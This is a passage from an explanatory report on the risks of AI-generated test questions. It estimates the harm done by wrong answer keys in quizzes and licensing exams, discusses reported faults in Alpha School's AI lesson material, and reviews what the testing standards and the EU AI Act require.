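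- r is the share of the harmed people whom a correction reaches.

The developer must then consider how serious each case is, because a false belief about Marie Curie and a failed licensing exam should not be counted as equal harms. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets similar criteria for treating further uses of AI as high-risk. The criteria, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, include the number of people affected, whether they can avoid the outcome, how easily it can be reversed, whether their age or position makes them vulnerable, and the likely benefits.

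The numbers in the next two examples are invented, except where the text names a study.

Suppose that the five faulty items missed by the detector go into a practice quiz, each with a wrong key, and that 2,000 students answer each one. If 30% of them come to believe the wrong answer, the quiz produces 5 × 2,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 false beliefs. Suppose also that each fault has an 80% chance of being reported and accepted by the publisher, and that the correction then reaches half of the misled students. This leaves 3,000 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 1,800 false beliefs. Most will concern small matters and affect nobody's grade, although a wrong dose in a quiz for nurses would be more serious.

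When more students take a test, a fault in it does more harm but is also more likely to be noticed. If one student in a hundred reports a given fault, at least one report is almost certain among 2,000 students. In a class of 25, the chance is only 22%, so a wrong answer key in a teacher's own quiz may go unreported for years. Publishers also have to separate correct reports from mistaken ones, which may outnumber them.

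Suppose a licensing exam has 4,000 candidates and one item with a wrong key. If 100 candidates finish one mark short of passing and 60 of them gave the right answer to the faulty item, those 60 should have passed. Some others will have passed by choosing the wrong answer in the key. Stahl and Applegate's statistical rules caught 85% of the wrong keys in their simulation. If the examiners have the same chance of finding the error, and can correct every score because they check before releasing the results, the expected number of wrongful fails is 60 × (1 − 0.85 × 1) = 9.

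Nine wrongful fails are far worse than nine false beliefs, since each person failed may lose a job and have to study for months more. Candidates cannot avoid the exam, and they have little chance to find the error because they rarely see the questions again. A correction made after the results are out can restore their scores, but it cannot make up for the months they have lost.

If the wrong key reflects a common misconception, statistics probably won't reveal the error, but fewer candidates will have given the right answer. If only 10 of the 100 answered correctly and there is no chance of the error being noticed, 10 candidates fail wrongly, about as many as before. This doesn't reduce the harm in a practice quiz, where a wrong key that matches a misconception confirms it for almost everyone.

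These estimates suggest different precautions. An examining board should pretest its items and investigate suspicious ones before it releases any results. A quiz publisher should make faults easy to report. Because deleting a faulty item protects only the students who have not reached it yet, the publisher should also record which students saw which version of each item, so that it can send the right answer to those who saw a faulty one.

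### Alpha School

Alpha School is a network of American private schools where children learn academic subjects from software for about two hours a day. Adults called guides motivate the pupils but do not plan lessons or grade homework. In early 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported on the software in *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, citing former employees and internal company documents. It reported that Alpha's AI had generated faulty lesson plans, which, according to the internal documents, sometimes did "more harm than good".

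The complaints also covered test material. WBUR's summary of a radio interview with the reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), mentions illogical multiple-choice questions. *AI School Praised by McMahon Reportedly Does "More Harm Than Good"* (Walker, 2026) quotes an internal assessment that called the accuracy of the AI's content "a concern".

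Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology, its privacy practices and its approach to AI. The statement describes the school's commitment to "research-backed education" but does not address the questions or the internal documents specifically. A spokesperson later said that the school's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything constantly", according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*

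Some of the criticism came from inside the company, which is reason enough to take the problem seriously, but the public evidence is too thin to estimate how common the faults were or to tell whether Alpha has fixed them. "Illogical" could describe a question with no right answer or one with silly wrong options, and only the first would lower a child's score. An internal document that lists faults may also show that a company was checking its work.

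Alpha's test scores can't show whether its lessons were faulty. The school has published strong results on a widely used test of reading and mathematics, but not the underlying data. Andrew McEachin of ETS, who helped to develop that test, told Scientific American that the results may reflect which children attend. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day*, reports that only 42% of Alpha's students met its goal of learning twice as fast in both mathematics and reading, but the goal is so ambitious that children could miss it even with flawless material.

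In the harm estimate, the number of children reached and the chance that someone notices a fault are easier to judge. Arshad reports about 1,500 students at Alpha's own schools and more than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina who use its platform, so a fault in a widely used lesson could reach thousands of children. At least at Alpha's own schools, someone is probably less likely to notice a fault than in an ordinary classroom, because no teacher prepares the lesson and works through the questions beforehand. However, a company that delivers its lessons by software can correct a question everywhere at once and knows which pupils have answered it.

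### What the testing standards require

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by AERA, NCME and the American Psychological Association (APA), apply whether a person or a machine writes the test items. They require test makers to produce evidence for each intended use of the scores, and to document how they wrote, reviewed, tried out and selected the items. The review should include expert judgement, statistical analysis or both. Test makers should record the qualifications of any experts who take part, and the training and instructions those experts received. An organisation that finds a material error in scores it has issued should send corrected scores as soon as it can to everyone who might rely on them.

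A developer who followed these rules would have to describe the model, the prompts, the edits and the checks, and show that the resulting items work. Saying that an expert had reviewed the items would not be enough. California's State Bar had no written requirements for its review panels, so it would have had trouble meeting this standard even if it had not used ChatGPT.

Under the Standards, test makers should also investigate unintended consequences that may come from a flaw in the test. Some assessment specialists want more, including WestEd (2026), an American research organisation, which calls evaluating social consequences "a fundamental requirement of establishing validity" in a presentation on the responsible use of AI. On that view, estimating the harm is part of justifying the use of a test at all.

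The Standards are professional guidance, not law, although courts and contracts may refer to them. They also state that instructors generally cannot apply them with full rigour to tests they make themselves. Teachers are therefore free to use generated quizzes without documented review, and in practice most companies that sell practice questions are too.

### Whether the EU AI Act reaches item writing

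The AI Act puts heavier duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. In education, its list covers systems intended for four purposes:

- deciding on access, admission or assignment to an institution
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

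Writing test items is not on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the list is exhaustive and that classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. So a tool that only drafts questions, which people then edit, assemble and score, is probably not high-risk. The same goes for a general chatbot that a teacher asks for ten questions on photosynthesis.

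The answer changes if the same product writes the questions, scores the responses and chooses the next lesson, because it then evaluates learning outcomes and steers learning. The draft guidelines treat linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so a provider could not avoid the rules by putting the question generator in a separate module. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself take the product off the list.

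The provider might still claim an exemption for "a preparatory task", arguing that writing a question comes before evaluating an answer. The Commission's draft guidelines limit this exemption to functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A wrong answer key does influence the score, which is a good argument against exempting a system that generates and scores a test automatically. The argument is weaker for a question bank that an examining board reviews and pretests. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final ruling.

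For now, the question has no practical effect, because the EU has delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that an amending regulation moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Most of the rest of the Act has applied since August 2026, including a duty for providers to add a machine-readable mark to generated text to identify it as artificial. This mark does not show whether a test question's answer key is right.

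### Cheap practice material and its critics

In the Education Week opinion article *You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn't*, Christina Cipriano, Corinne Huggins-Manley and Lu (2026) concede that AI is fast but advise against using it, giving five reasons for caution when building, scoring or interpreting tests. The 74's *AI-created quizzes can save teachers time while boosting student achievement* (2024) argued for using AI to create classroom quizzes, on the grounds that frequent testing helps students learn and a model can draft a quiz in seconds.

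The case for generated quizzes is stronger than their error rates suggest. Roediger and Marsh's four-option test raised later correct answers by 21 percentage points when students had read the passage. If the same gain applied here, a student who worked through all 950 sound items in the unchecked set of 1,000 would remember about 200 more facts. The 50 faulty items could teach at most 50 false facts, if each had a single wrong key, and the distractors in the sound items would teach about 38 more false facts. These totals are only illustrative because the experiment measured short-term memory of ordinary passages. Still, they suggest that practising with an imperfect quiz can be better than not practising.

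Good practice questions already exist for popular exams, though, and some are free. Google added full-length SAT practice tests to Gemini in January 2026 in partnership with The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company. A student has time for a few hundred questions at most, so a smaller set of checked questions is more useful than a supply of thousands. New material is most valuable where little exists, such as the history of one town or reading passages in a minority language. Models are also most likely to invent facts on these subjects, and developers have the fewest references for checking them.

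The benefit may also come from practice rather than the AI. Scientific American cites a review of 28 studies in which AI tutoring systems had generally positive effects, but hardly any advantage over systems that used active learning without AI. Companies have also done little to show that their AI features help. *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026) reports that only one of ten vendors in a review by the nonprofit EdReports supplied independent evidence of better results. Vendors also update their AI without telling schools, so a teacher who checked a product's questions in September may be using a different model by January.

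Much of the time saved in drafting goes into checking. In the SAT experiment, the researcher's work shifted from writing questions to specifying, verifying and recovering from tool failures. Checking a ten-question quiz is still manageable. A teacher who covers the key and answers each question first will find most of the wrong ones in the time it takes a student to do the quiz, and can look up the dates. Drafting was never the main expense of a licensing exam, and a board that saves money on it still has to pay for the reviewers and the pretest. The critics' advice is therefore right for exams whose results count, but too strict for practice quizzes that a knowledgeable teacher has worked through. It matters most for practice material that no one has solved before it reaches students.
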